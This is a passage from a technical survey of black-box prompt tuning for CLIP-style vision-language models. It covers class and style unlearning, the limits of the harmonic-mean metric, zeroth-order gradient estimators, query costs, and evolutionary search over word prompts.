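CoOp used the same birds and the same losses and did better on both measures, so overlap does not explain why the evolutionary search ended up below the untouched model. The remaining difference must come from the search itself or from the smaller space it explores.

Giving more weight to the retain loss restored retain accuracy to its original level but lowered forget error by 8.4 points. The weighted search beat CBBT on both measures, and the unweighted search beat Black-Box Tuning on both. Leading on both measures is a stronger result than leading in H, though some of the margins are smaller than the variation between runs.

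A different method shows a similar pattern across datasets. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, leave the prompt alone and multiply every image embedding by a matrix W. With the text embeddings of the forget and retain classes in the columns of T_f and T_r, they choose the W that minimises

‖W − I‖² + λ‖WT_f‖² + μ‖WT_r − T_r‖²

The first term keeps W close to doing nothing, the second shrinks the directions of the forget texts, and the third preserves those of the retain texts. The best W has an exact formula, so the method needs the embeddings but no search or images. With ViT-B/16 and 40 per cent of the classes forgotten, accuracy on the forget classes fell below 0.4 per cent on all four datasets tested this way. Retain accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the everyday objects of Caltech101, 1.2 on flowers, 5.4 on car models and 8.0 on dog breeds. On CUB, with 50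 species forgotten, it fell from 38.50 to 25.60 per cent. Apart from the flowers, retain accuracy fell more where the classes resembled one another more.

### Forgetting a style of image instead of a class

The overlap is much greater when the forget and retain images show the same objects. Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped develop Black-Box Forgetting, reran the method on this problem in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They wanted CLIP to recognise a real car but not a drawing of one, so that a driving system would ignore cars on roadside advertisements. They kept the same two losses but applied the retain loss to images in one style and the forget loss to images in another.

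The evolved prompts mostly failed to make the model forget one style while staying accurate on the rest. When the model had to forget one of four styles, forget error was 19.74 per cent on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of object, and 20.03 per cent on Mini DomainNet, which has 126. Retain accuracy was about 81 per cent on both. On ImageNet photographs and sketches, forget error reached 65.91 per cent, but retain accuracy was only 35.92 per cent.

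Kawamura and colleagues say that CLIP's embeddings of different styles are thoroughly mixed. As evidence, they report that a classifier identified the style of Office-Home images with 25.80 per cent accuracy before unlearning and 79.43 per cent after their method, which trains the model to separate the styles. The first figure is almost exactly chance for four styles, but it is weak evidence of mixing because the classifier might not have learned anything yet.

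A text prompt may also be the wrong tool for this task. If the prompt added the same "photograph" direction v to every class's text embedding, every class score for an image f would rise by about f·v, and the softmax cancels any amount that all scores share. To separate photographs from sketches, the prompt has to change the differences between class scores in a way that depends on style. Kawamura and colleagues also trained vectors inside the image encoder, using gradients and the same two losses, and reached forget errors of 39.88 and 49.40 per cent on the two smaller datasets. This did better than the evolved text prompt, but the method both used gradients and acted on the image, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

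### Which classes, and how many

Choosing the first 40 per cent of a list as the forget classes is arbitrary, and Kuwana and colleagues tried 18 other selections on CIFAR-10, with one to nine forget classes. Forget error ranged from 92.40 to 99.52 per cent and H from 92.16 to 99.51. Here are six of the 18 selections.

| Forget classes | Forget error | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 98.33 | 90.49 |
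| bird | 93.10 | 91.24 |
| automobile, bird, cat, deer | 92.74 | 93.79 |
| deer, dog, frog, horse | 99.52 | 93.57 |
| all except airplane and automobile | 97.76 | 98.12 |
| all except airplane | 99.09 | 99.93 |

The first set of four classes separates automobiles from trucks, cats from dogs and deer from horses, whereas the second keeps deer and horses together. If overlap between classes is the problem, the first set should be harder to forget, and its forget error is almost 7 points lower. But that error varied by 9 points between runs, and retain accuracy was almost the same for both sets, so this is only weak evidence that overlap matters.

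Retain accuracy rises steadily with the number of forget classes. With one class forgotten it is about 91 per cent, close to the untouched model's 90 per cent over all ten classes. With nine forgotten it is almost perfect, because the task is easier. A model that answered "airplane", the one retained class, for every image would score 100 per cent on both forget error and retain accuracy. Kuwana and colleagues also compared the methods as the share of forget classes grew, which is more useful because the easier task helps all of them. Forget error tended to fall for Black-Box Tuning, and less so for CBBT, but held steady for latent context sharing.

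In one experiment on ImageNet30, the prompt also damaged classes that it had not been tuned to suppress or retain. Only half of the forget classes had training images, so the prompt was not tuned on the other half. Forget error was still 81.56 per cent. The test set has 100 images per class, so even if the model got every image of the first six classes wrong, it must have misclassified at least 63 per cent of the images of the other six. Unmodified CLIP misclassifies about 1 per cent. Accuracy on the retained classes, which the prompt had been tuned to protect, stayed at 98.78 per cent.

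This matters to anyone who later adds a class to the list. Retain accuracy would not show this effect, because it covers only the classes that the retain loss protects. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) reports a similar effect when the weights change. In that paper, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the retained images from 54.7 to 87.1 per cent, while accuracy on five wider tests fell to less than half its original level. A prompt is safer in one respect, since the operator can restore the original model by removing it.

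### Simpler ways to forget

Perhaps a model would forget some classes if one simply trained it on the others. Kuwana and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on the retain classes only. Forget error reached 44.21 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a deviation of 11 points, and 1.36 per cent on ImageNet30. On CIFAR-100 and CUB it fell slightly below that of the untouched model, so the training had made CLIP a little better at the classes it was supposed to forget. Neglect is not enough, and the forget loss is doing real work. (The results for CUB match those of CoOp with only the retain loss to the last digit, deviations included, so the "fine-tuning" was probably prompt training and left the weights alone. Training the weights might have caused more forgetting.)

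They also trained new networks on the retain classes alone. With 96 training images on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 39.94 per cent on the test images and a ViT-B/16 reached 29.76. On CUB both stayed below 2 per cent. Such low scores are expected when training from scratch on so few images. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet should have been a fairer test, but the ResNet-18 reached only 67.00 per cent on ImageNet30 and the ViT-B/16 only 27.41. ImageNet30 is a subset of ImageNet, so these networks had presumably already learned its classes, and the further training must have made them less accurate. A more careful procedure would probably have produced a much stronger baseline.

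Another alternative uses no images at all. For a forget class with text embedding z_c, it looks for a replacement z that minimises

log [exp(z_c·z / τ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ·z / τ)]

where the zᵢ are the text embeddings of the retain classes. The loss falls as z moves away from the original text and towards the texts of the retain classes.

| Dataset | Names only: forget error / retain accuracy | Latent context sharing |
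|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.04 / 85.61 | 96.10 / 94.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.68 / 47.14 | 93.37 / 71.52 |
| CUB | 99.79 / 35.13 | 89.29 / 44.81 |
| ImageNet30 | 90.72 / 58.04 | 95.94 / 98.67 |

The names-only method forgets more on three datasets, but it damages the retained classes far more. On ImageNet30, retain accuracy falls by 40 points from the unmodified model's 98.00. Kuwana and colleagues think the replaced text comes so close to the text of the retain classes that it attracts their images. The method was more useful as a supplement. When half of the forget classes on ImageNet30 had no training images, applying it to those classes raised forget error from 81.56 to 86.56 per cent without hurting retain accuracy, although the deviation of 8 points is larger than the gain.

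Later research has made CLIP forget classes without using images, both in *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* and with the matrix of Mishra and colleagues. Neither method is a prompt search, and Mishra and colleagues did not compare their results with Black-Box Forgetting. *Pre-Forgettable Models* (2025) avoids the problem at the design stage by giving each class its own learned prompt. To forget a class, the operator deletes its prompt, which amounts to removing its name from the list of candidates, and the model divides the probability among the remaining classes.

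### What H hides

Scores like H are still common. *Unlearning without Forgetting* (2026), for example, a benchmark whose tasks include object detection, summarises its results with the harmonic mean of a forget score and a retain score.

Suppose an untouched model has a retain accuracy of 90 per cent, and two searches produce these invented prompts:

| Prompt | Forget error | Retain accuracy | H |
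|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 90 | 87.4 |
| B | 98 | 80 | 88.1 |

Prompt B scores better on H, but few people would choose it for the driving system that motivated the research. Prompt A leaves the recognition of pedestrians and traffic signs as good as before, although the model still occasionally identifies an irrelevant object such as a sofa. Prompt B doubles the error rate on the classes the system needs, from 10 to 20 per cent of images.

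The formula for H determines how much retain accuracy counts relative to forget error, and this weighting does not reflect what a user needs. For small changes, one point of retain accuracy raises H as much as (e/a)² points of forget error, where e is the forget error and a the retain accuracy. At the result for latent context sharing on CIFAR-10, the two count about equally. On CUB, a point of retain accuracy counts as much as 4 points of forget error, because CLIP is bad at recognising birds to begin with. For the untouched model on CIFAR-10, it counts for less than a hundredth of a point.

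H also doesn't account for the model's starting retain accuracy. A retain accuracy of 65 per cent gives the same H whether it started at 60 or 75. Because retain accuracy is an average, it can hide serious damage to a single class. ImageNet has 600 retain classes in this experiment, so if the model stopped recognising one of them entirely, the average would fall by only about 0.1 points. The classes most at risk are those that look like a forget class, but the paper gives no results for individual classes.

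A curve showing the attainable combinations of forget error and retain accuracy would be more informative. To draw one, a researcher could repeat the search with several different weights on the retain loss and plot the results. A user could then choose the lowest retain accuracy they would accept and read off how much forgetting it allows. The curve would also make two methods easier to compare, since one might be better when only a small loss of retain accuracy is acceptable and the other when a larger loss is.

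The two searches on CUB give two points on such a curve, one with 89.29 per cent forget error and 44.81 per cent retain accuracy, the other with 80.87 and 46.65. An operator can also reach the points in between by choosing between the two prompts at random for each image. Using the second prompt for 87 per cent of images would keep retain accuracy at untouched CLIP's 46.41 per cent and give a forget error of about 82 per cent, 7 points below the headline figure. This estimate is rough because retain accuracy varies by about 1 point. CoOp reached 98.09 per cent forget error at a slightly higher retain accuracy, so a much better curve is possible on these classes than the evolutionary search found.

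## Estimated gradients and the cost in queries

With the help of true gradients, CoOp suppressed the forget classes more fully than the evolutionary search did on four of the five datasets in the previous section. Someone who can't see inside the model can still estimate a gradient by nudging the prompt and measuring how the loss changes. This approach, called zeroth-order optimisation, is the main alternative to evolution strategies for black-box prompts. Both require calls to the model, so a fair comparison has to count those calls, but papers count them in different ways.

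### A gradient from two outputs

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one number at a time. For a single CLIP context token this takes 513 calls, one for the current prompt and one for each of its 512 numbers. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the numbers at once in a random direction. It needs two calls, however long the prompt is:

ĝ = z × [L(θ + cz) − L(θ − cz)] / (2c)

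Here θ holds the prompt's values, L is the loss, c is a small positive number, and z is a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fraction is the slope of the loss along z. Each step moves the prompt against the gradient estimate ĝ, θ ← θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size.

Suppose a prompt has only two values, x and y, and the loss is x² + 4y². At the point (1, 0.5) the loss is 2 and the true gradient is (2, 4), which the searcher doesn't know. With c = 0.1 and a random draw of z = (1, −1), the two calls return

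L(1.1, 0.4) = 1.85
L(0.9, 0.6) = 2.25

The slope is (1.85 − 2.25) / 0.2 = −2, so the estimate is (−2, 2). A step with η = 0.05 takes the prompt to (1.1, 0.4), where the loss is 1.85. The loss fell, although x moved the wrong way. A draw of z = (1, 1) would have given the estimate (6, 6). The average of (−2, 2) and (6, 6) is (2, 4), the true gradient, so SPSA is right on average but can be far off in any one step.

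The error in the estimated gradient grows with the number of values in the prompt. Each estimate lies along a single random direction, and in d dimensions its squared length averages d times that of the true gradient. In the example, the average is (8 + 72) / 2 = 40, twice the true gradient's 20. Averaging over N directions divides the noise in the squared length by N but also multiplies the number of calls by N. Park and colleagues derive a bound on the average squared gradient that shrinks in proportion to √(d/T) after T steps. A prompt with ten times as many values therefore needs ten times as many steps to reach the same bound.

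SPSA also uses the size of the difference between two losses, whereas CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses. SPSA divides this difference by 2c, so a small c magnifies any error in the losses. If c is 0.01 and each loss is off by up to 0.01, the estimated slope can be off by 1. Scoring both prompts on the same images removes most of the error from the choice of images, but not the error from a service rounding its outputs.

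### BlackVIP, CBBT and ZIP

BlackVIP changes the image and leaves the text alone. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an extended version of the method, which the same group first published in 2023. A small network, the Coordinator, produces a pattern for each image, and the method adds it to the pixels. The Coordinator begins with a fixed encoder that summarises the image. It joins the summary to a learned vector for the task, and a small decoder turns the result into a pattern the size of the image. The search adjusts only the task vector and the decoder, about 9,000 numbers, compared with 69,000 for a method that learns the pixels directly. A smaller variant replaces the encoder with principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary, and has about 1,000. The caller only has to send images and read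 class probabilities, so BlackVIP needs less access than any method that inserts vectors into the text encoder.

To steady the estimates, Oh and colleagues add momentum:

m ← βm − ηĝ(θ + βm)
θ ← θ + m

The vector m carries over part of the previous move, so errors that point in different directions partly cancel. The method, called SPSA-GC (GC stands for gradient correction), also estimates the gradient at the point where momentum alone would take the parameters, which lets it correct a bad move sooner. On CLEVR, where the task is to count objects, SPSA-GC trained the Coordinator better than plain SPSA and two other zeroth-order methods.

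With 16 images per class, BlackVIP raised CLIP's average accuracy over 14 datasets from 57.6 to 64.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from a few datasets on which CLIP had low accuracy to begin with. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 18.1 to 44.3 per cent, but on ImageNet only from 66.7 to 67.1. Learning the pixels directly with SPSA-GC gave an average of 58.8 per cent, while true gradients gave 71.1 with the same pixels, so the estimated gradients missed a much better solution for the 69,000 pixel values.

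CBBT, the method that Guo and colleagues developed, estimates the gradient of a text prompt. It measures the slope from one side:

ĝ = b × ε × [L(θ + βε) − L(θ)] / β

Here ε is a random direction of length 1, β is the size of the nudge, and b is a scaling factor, which CBBT sets to the number of values in the prompt. A smaller b would make the estimates less noisy but too short on average. All the directions share one call for the current prompt, so q directions need q + 1 calls instead of 2q. CBBT passes the averaged estimate to Adam, a standard optimiser that adds momentum and adjusts the step for each value separately.

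Guo and colleagues use 256 directions per step and a prompt of a single token. With ViT-B/16, this averaged 75.5 per cent over 11 datasets, compared with 65.2 for hand-written prompts and 77.0 for CoOp with one token. With only one training image per class, the estimated gradients gave better results than the true ones on all three datasets tested. Guo and colleagues suggest that true gradients overfit when data are so scarce.

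If the service also returns image embeddings, a prompt search may add too little to justify the extra calls. Tip-Adapter, a small network trained on the embeddings without gradients from the model, reached 81.7 per cent on its own and 81.9 per cent with CBBT's prompt.

ZIP searches 417 values, using plain SPSA with five directions per step. Its addition is a limit on the length of each step. If the estimate is longer than √δ, where δ is the number of values, ZIP shortens it to that length:

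θ ← θ − ηαĝ, with α = min(√δ / ‖ĝ‖, 1)

For 417 values the limit is 20.4. Park and colleagues argue that a good limit is the standard deviation of the estimated gradient, which they say grows as √δ. But by their formula the standard deviation also depends on the length of the true gradient and the number of directions. With five directions, an estimate is typically √(417/5) = 9.1 times as long as the true gradient. ZIP therefore starts to shorten steps when the true gradient is longer than about 2.2, and would do so at the same length with 4,000 values. Multiplying the loss by ten would make the gradient ten times as long, so ZIP would shorten many more steps.

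The limit works well in practice. Without it, average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 62.5 to 58.0 per cent. On Caltech101 and a pets dataset, a limit of √δ performed close to the best of a wide range of limits.

The next table applies the theory above to the three methods. Its last column gives the typical length of the noise in one estimate as a multiple of the true gradient's length.

| Search | Values | Directions per step | Noise |
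|---|---|---|---|
| CBBT, main experiments | 512 | 256 | 1.4 |
| CBBT, comparison of optimisers | 512 | 10 | 7.1 |
| ZIP | 417 | 5 | 9.1 |
| BlackVIP, with five directions | about 9,000 | 5 | 42 |

A noisy estimate can still be a good use of calls. ZIP can take about 25 steps with the number of calls CBBT needs for one step with 256 directions, and much of the noise cancels over those steps.

### CMA-ES against estimated gradients

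Guo and colleagues compared their estimator with CMA-ES and SPSA-GC on the EuroSAT satellite images, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and a one-token prompt. Each method ran for 750 iterations, with ten calls per iteration.

| Optimiser | Accuracy on EuroSAT |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 61.9 |
| SPSA-GC | 60.1 |
| CBBT | 62.6 |

CMA-ES converged faster but kept fluctuating late in training. They conclude that their estimator suits vision-language models better, but a lead of 0.7 points on one dataset, with no figures for the variation between runs, is weak evidence for that. The test also put CMA-ES at a disadvantage, because it had to search all 512 values with a population of ten, less than half the default of 22, and 750 generations are far too few to learn a covariance matrix of that size.

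The number of calls mattered much more than the optimiser. On the same dataset, with the same encoder and prompt length, CBBT scored 77.3 per cent with 256 directions per step, nearly 15 points more than with ten.

In the forgetting experiments of Kuwana and colleagues, CMA-ES with shared contexts had a higher H than CBBT on all five datasets, by 1.1 to 9.4 points. Unlike the EuroSAT test, those experiments used ViT-B/16 and an objective that combined two losses, and they ranked the methods by H. CBBT had higher retain accuracy on every dataset, so a measure that gave retain accuracy more weight could reverse the ranking.

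The space each method searched probably matters more. On EuroSAT, both methods adjusted the same 512 values. In the forgetting experiments, CMA-ES searched 40 or 2,000 latent values, while CBBT normally works on the full context vectors, which would be 2,048 or 8,192 numbers at the prompt lengths used there. When CMA-ES searched latent contexts without sharing (the per-token version of Black-Box Tuning), its H was lower than CBBT's on CIFAR-10 (85.69 against 93.48), slightly lower on ImageNet, and higher on the other three datasets. Which optimiser does better therefore depends on the parametrisation and the dataset.

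CBBT and CMA-ES may also have used different numbers of calls, but Kuwana and colleagues do not report how many CBBT made. At 256 directions per step, the 8,000 evaluations that CMA-ES used on CIFAR-10 would allow only 31 steps. Running CBBT's estimator on the shared latent contexts, with the same number of calls as CMA-ES, would show which optimiser is better for this task.

CBBT might not benefit from the smaller space. Guo and colleagues tried a random projection like the one in Black-Box Tuning, and accuracy fell a lot even when they removed only a small proportion of the dimensions. ZIP, however, estimates gradients in a projected space and does well, possibly because its eight tokens start from 4,096 numbers, whereas a single token has few dimensions to lose.

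### What a forgetting run costs

On CIFAR-10, the search in *Black-Box Forgetting* evaluates 8,000 candidates over 400 generations. The model compares each candidate's own ten class texts with 160 training images, so the whole run needs 12.8 million scores. The number of calls depends on how much the service accepts in one request. In the table, each request costs 0.12 cents, based on an estimate by Oh and colleagues that 10,000 calls to Clarifai, a commercial image service, would cost 12 dollars.

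| Contents of one request | Requests | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, all class texts, all images | 400 | 0.48 |
| One prompt, all class texts, all images | 8,000 | 9.60 |
| One prompt, all class texts, one image | 1.28 million | 1,536 |
| One prompt, one class text, one image | 12.8 million | 15,360 |

The prices are only illustrative, since a service that accepted 160 images at once would probably charge for each one. But the same search could cost less than $1 or more than $15,000, so a query count is hard to interpret unless the paper defines what it counts as a query.

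Caching would save most of the computation. A text prompt does not affect the image embeddings, so the service could encode the 160 images once and reuse the results. The run would then take 80,000 text encodings and 160 image encodings. Without caching, it takes 80,000 text encodings and 1.28 million image encodings, about 17 times as many in total. Kuwana and colleagues assume that the caller never receives image embeddings, so the model's owner would have to do the caching.

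They do not say whether their program cached anything, but their running times suggest that it did not. The next table divides the number of encodings by the running time, first assuming that the program encoded every image again for each candidate, then assuming that it encoded only the texts.

| Dataset | Candidates | Images | Classes | Minutes | Per second, images and texts | Per second, texts only |
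|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 160 | 10 | 120 | 189 | 11 |
| ImageNet30 | 8,000 | 480 | 30 | 400 | 170 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16,000 | 400 | 100 | 600 | 222 | 44 |
| CUB | 16,000 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 178 | 89 |

The same graphics card should work at roughly the same speed on every dataset. The calculated speeds are nearly constant if we assume the program encoded the images each time, but vary almost ninefold if we assume it cached them, which suggests it didn't cache them. With caching, the two-hour run on CIFAR-10 could probably have taken minutes.

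These times also suggest that the separate parts of the latent context did not take turns, which was left open earlier. If they had, each generation would have scored 100 or 340 prompts instead of 20, and the implied speed would range from about 940 to 3,800 encodings per second. The times fit 20 prompts per generation much better.

None of these counts includes tuning. Kuwana and colleagues chose their settings on validation images, and each setting they tried must have required another full or partial run.

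### ZIP on a small budget

Park and colleagues count one query each time the model returns the loss for one prompt on a batch of 128 images. Each update takes ten queries, two for each of the five directions. Their standard budget of 5,000 queries therefore allows 500 updates, during which the model scores 640,000 images, counting repeats. Counted the same way, the CIFAR-10 forgetting run, in which the model scores 1.28 million images, would take 10,000 queries, and the CIFAR-100 run would take 50,000.

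ZIP needs only the loss, which Park and colleagues consider safer for the model's owner to release than logits. The service must accept soft prompts and compute the loss itself, so the caller has to send the correct labels with the images. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT and Gemini do not support this kind of access.

They compared ZIP with BlackVIP, BPT-VLM and BAR, an older method that shrinks each image and learns a frame of pixels around it. The table gives average accuracy over 13 datasets with 16 training images per class.

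| Method | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt (no search) | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| BAR | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| BlackVIP | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| BPT-VLM | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| ZIP | 63.4 | 64.7 |

At 5,000 queries, ZIP scored 7.7 points higher than BAR, 6.8 higher than BlackVIP and 7.8 higher than BPT-VLM, and all three of those methods did worse than a hand-written prompt. At 20,000 queries all three beat the hand-written prompt, and ZIP's leads shrank to 5.3, 4.9 and 3.8 points. ZIP's main advantage is that it gets most of its improvement early. The extra 15,000 queries added only 1.3 points to its score, compared with 5.3 for BPT-VLM.

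ZIP's gains also vary widely between datasets. At 5,000 queries it raised accuracy on house numbers from 19.2 to 47.8 per cent, but on ImageNet it scored 66.2, slightly below the hand-written prompt's 66.7. With 20,000 queries it reached 67.2, while BlackVIP, according to Park and colleagues, needed 625,000 to reach 67.1. ZIP also had the highest average with SigLIP, a different vision-language model, at 46.9 per cent against 43.4 for BlackVIP.

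The headline claim that ZIP is 48 per cent more query-efficient than the next-best method is based on an easy target. It compares how many queries each method needed to reach the weakest method's best accuracy on each dataset. It doesn't show how many queries another method would need to match ZIP's final accuracy.

The budget also leaves out the training of ZIP's starting prompt, which comes from another task, and the runs needed to choose its settings. Park and colleagues list four possible step sizes, four rates for reducing them, three sizes for the nudge c and two rates for reducing that. Trying every combination would take 96 runs, or 480,000 queries. They do not say how many they tried.

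BPT-VLM did poorly in the ZIP experiments, although Yu and colleagues reported that it beat CoOp. Their comparison probably used CoOp's results with a weaker image encoder, as explained earlier, but BPT-VLM's own accuracy was also much higher in their paper. On EuroSAT, its shallow version reached 86.11 per cent there, compared with 53.0 per cent at 5,000 queries and 65.8 per cent at 20,000 in the ZIP experiments.

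The limited budget explains at least part of this. Yu and colleagues recommend searching 1,000 latent values. At the ideal rate given earlier for a round bowl, a search over that many values would still be 29 per cent of its starting distance from the optimum after 5,000 candidates, and less than 1 per cent after 20,000. A real loss is harder to optimise than a round bowl. The 13-point rise on EuroSAT between the two budgets confirms that the search was far from finished at 5,000. The remaining 20-point gap may come from an even larger budget in the original paper or from different settings, such as scoring candidates on batches instead of the whole training set.

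### Searching at test time without labels

The methods described so far tune a prompt on labelled images and then use it unchanged. Meng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, instead run CMA-ES on the unlabelled images the user wants to classify. Their method, B²TPT, takes 32 test images at a time and searches over 200 latent values, which fixed random matrices expand into a text prompt and an image prompt. It evaluates 30 candidates in each of four generations, or 120 per batch.

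B²TPT uses CLIP's own predictions as labels in place of true ones. For the first three generations, these are the predictions CLIP makes with its usual prompt. In the last generation, when the usual prompt and the new one give different predictions for an image, B²TPT takes the more confident prediction. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy against these labels.

With ViT-B/16, B²TPT raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 63.58 to 69.87 per cent, compared with 65.47 for the best gradient-based methods for tuning at test time. The comparison isn't quite even, because at least one of those methods, TPT, adapts to a single image at a time, whereas B²TPT uses 32 together. On ImageNet and four variants of it, such as sketches, B²TPT raised the average from 59.11 to 63.68.

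Surprisingly, average accuracy on four datasets rose from 58.08 to 63.85 per cent even when Meng and colleagues used only CLIP's original predictions as labels. The rule about confidence added only one more point. A prompt that fitted those labels perfectly would repeat all of CLIP's mistakes, so the gain must come from fitting them imperfectly. Perhaps one prompt for 32 images can reproduce the regular pattern in the labels but not the scattered errors. The search also appears to carry its distribution over from one batch to the next, so it may gradually adapt to what the whole dataset has in common. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

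B²TPT avoids labelling but needs far more model calls when classifying images. The model processes each test image 120 times during the search, and the encodings can't be cached because every candidate changes the image prompt. Classifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way takes 6 million image encodings. ZIP's budget of 5,000 queries amounts to 640,000 encodings, a total B²TPT reaches after about 5,300 test images. For a service that classifies images continuously, labelling a few images per class and tuning once would soon be cheaper.

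## Evolving prompts made of ordinary words

CMA-ES, CBBT and ZIP all produce vectors, which cannot be used with a service that accepts only text. A word-level search produces ordinary text, so its result can be used wherever a person could type a prompt. Words are harder to search, however, because they have no numerical scale. CMA-ES can move a vector slightly or average several vectors, but it cannot take a small step from "photo" to "drawing" or average the two words.

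### Mutation, crossover and selection

Most word-level searches use ideas from genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates. Mutation changes one candidate, crossover combines two, and selection keeps those with the best scores. Like CMA-ES, the search proposes candidates, ranks them and proposes more like the best, but it has no step size or covariance matrix to adapt. Random changes to words mostly produce nonsense, so a language model often writes the variants to keep them plausible.

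*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian et al., 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to find a text from which an image generator will reproduce a given picture. A VLM first writes ten descriptions of the picture. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two descriptions at random and takes the better one. The VLM then merges two parents into a child while looking at the picture, and sometimes makes one to three corrections to the child. The child's score is the average similarity between the picture and several images generated from the child. The algorithm keeps the best ten of the parents and children. This gave closer reconstructions than having the VLM write the same total of 60 prompts at once and keeping the best.

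Other methods drop the separate operators. In *IPO* (2024), a language model receives earlier CLIP prompts with their scores and writes new ones. *GLOV* (2024) uses a similar loop, in which the score is the only link between the language model and the VLM. The language model has to be capable enough to write a general prompt. *IPO* tried several open multimodal models in this role, but they described the images instead.

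### ProAPO step by step

Calling a language model in every round is slow and expensive. Qu, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *ProAPO*, call it only to build a library of texts and then search for the best combination of them. A candidate in ProAPO is a set of texts for every class. The score of class c for image x is the average cosine over that class's texts D(c):

s(x, c) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ cos(x, d), summed over the texts d in D(c)

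The search begins with templates that all classes share, such as "a photo of a {}", where the class name fills the gap. It then adds descriptions of individual classes, such as the colour of a gull's head. Each round has two steps:

- **Edits.** For each surviving candidate, the algorithm adds a text from the library, removes a text and replaces a text. It does this eight times, which gives 24 new candidates, and keeps the best few.
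- **Crossover and mutation.** The algorithm joins the texts of two survivors into one larger set. It then draws a random set of the same size from the library and the joined set together. It does this eight times and again keeps the best few.

Qu and colleagues describe mutation as adding new texts to a candidate, but their printed algorithm replaces the whole set. If all the candidate's texts come from the library, the mutated version keeps only the number of texts.

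The score to maximise is

F = accuracy + α × average of log s(x, y)

where y is the correct class of image x. Qu and colleagues call the second term an entropy constraint, but it doesn't measure entropy. It rewards a high score for the correct class, much as the retain loss does.

Here is an invented example with one photograph for each of ten breeds of pet. To keep it short, the search retains two candidates, edits only the best one, and uses α = 1. The library contains five templates:

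- A: a photo of a {}
- B: a blurry photo of a {}
- C: a photo of a {}, a type of pet
- D: a drawing of a {}
- E: a close-up photo of a {}

| Round | Operation | Texts | Accuracy | Average log | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A | 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 1 | Add C | A, C | 0.7 | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| 1 | Replace A with E | E | 0.7 | −0.95 | −0.25 |
| 1 | Crossover | A, C, E | 0.8 | −0.82 | −0.02 |
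| 1 | Mutation | B, C, D | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Add B | A, B, C, E | 0.7 | −0.88 | −0.18 |
| 2 | Remove A | C, E | 0.8 | −0.74 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Replace A with D | C, D, E | 0.7 | −0.91 | −0.21 |
| 2 | Crossover | A, C, E | 0.8 | −0.82 | −0.02 |
| 2 | Mutation | B, C, E | 0.8 | −0.79 | 0.01 |

In round 1, the edits leave {A, C} and {E} as the best two candidates, and crossover joins them into {A, C, E}. In round 2, removing A from this set gives {C, E}, the best candidate of all. Crossover then joins {C, E} with {A, C, E}, which only produces {A, C, E} again. Three different sets classify eight of the ten photographs correctly, and only the second term of F separates them.

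### What ProAPO's search added

Qu and colleagues tested ProAPO on 13 datasets with one training image per class. Their library used descriptions from CuPL, an earlier method in which GPT-3 describes each class without any search. The table gives average accuracy.

| CLIP encoder | "a photo of a {}" | CuPL descriptions, no search | ProAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 65.0 |
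| ViT-B/16 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.5 |

CuPL already provided about half of the improvement, or slightly more. Some of the rest came from a richer library, since leaving out synonyms for the class names reduced the improvement by 1.4 points with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/32, ProAPO improved on CuPL by 12.5 points on the EuroSAT satellite images but only 0.3 on ImageNet.

In the ablations, also with ViT-B/32, all the operators helped. Adding texts alone gave 63.3 per cent, and all three edits together gave 64.0. Crossover alone raised this to 64.5, mutation alone to 64.3, and both to 65.0. Across the 13 datasets, crossover produced a new best candidate 91 times and mutation only 32 times, as one would expect if mutation mostly draws sets at random.

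The second term of F mattered more than any operator. When α was set to 0, accuracy alone guided the search, and the average was 62.3 per cent, the same as CuPL without a search. Accuracy measured on one image per class is apparently too coarse to choose among so many combinations. Although ProAPO sends only text, it therefore needs a service that returns similarity scores.

On ImageNet, the search took 15 minutes on one graphics card, after an hour building the library. To save time, it optimises descriptions only for small groups of classes. Each group contains one of the classes with the lowest accuracy, or one of those that gain most from descriptions, along with the classes CLIP confuses it with. Optimising every class took 306 minutes and raised the average by just 0.2 points.

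At the default settings, the ImageNet search scores at least 1,440 candidates, but it doesn't have to call the model for each one. Every candidate combines texts from a fixed library, so a caller could get the cosine similarity between each text and each image once, then calculate all the scores offline. A vector search can't do this, because each of its candidates is a new prompt.

### Asking ChatGPT for a better template

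Liu and colleagues score templates by accuracy alone, but they search for a single template that all classes share. They began with a million image captions and replaced a noun phrase in each with a gap for the class name, which gave about two million templates. Their program draws 100 of these at random and measures their accuracy on the training images. It sends ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the best 15 and the worst 15, with a request for a better template of fewer than 15 words. It scores the reply, adds it to the pool and sends a new request, ten times in all. Because ChatGPT's replies vary, the program runs this search 50 times from each starting set of 100 templates, and it uses 20 different sets.

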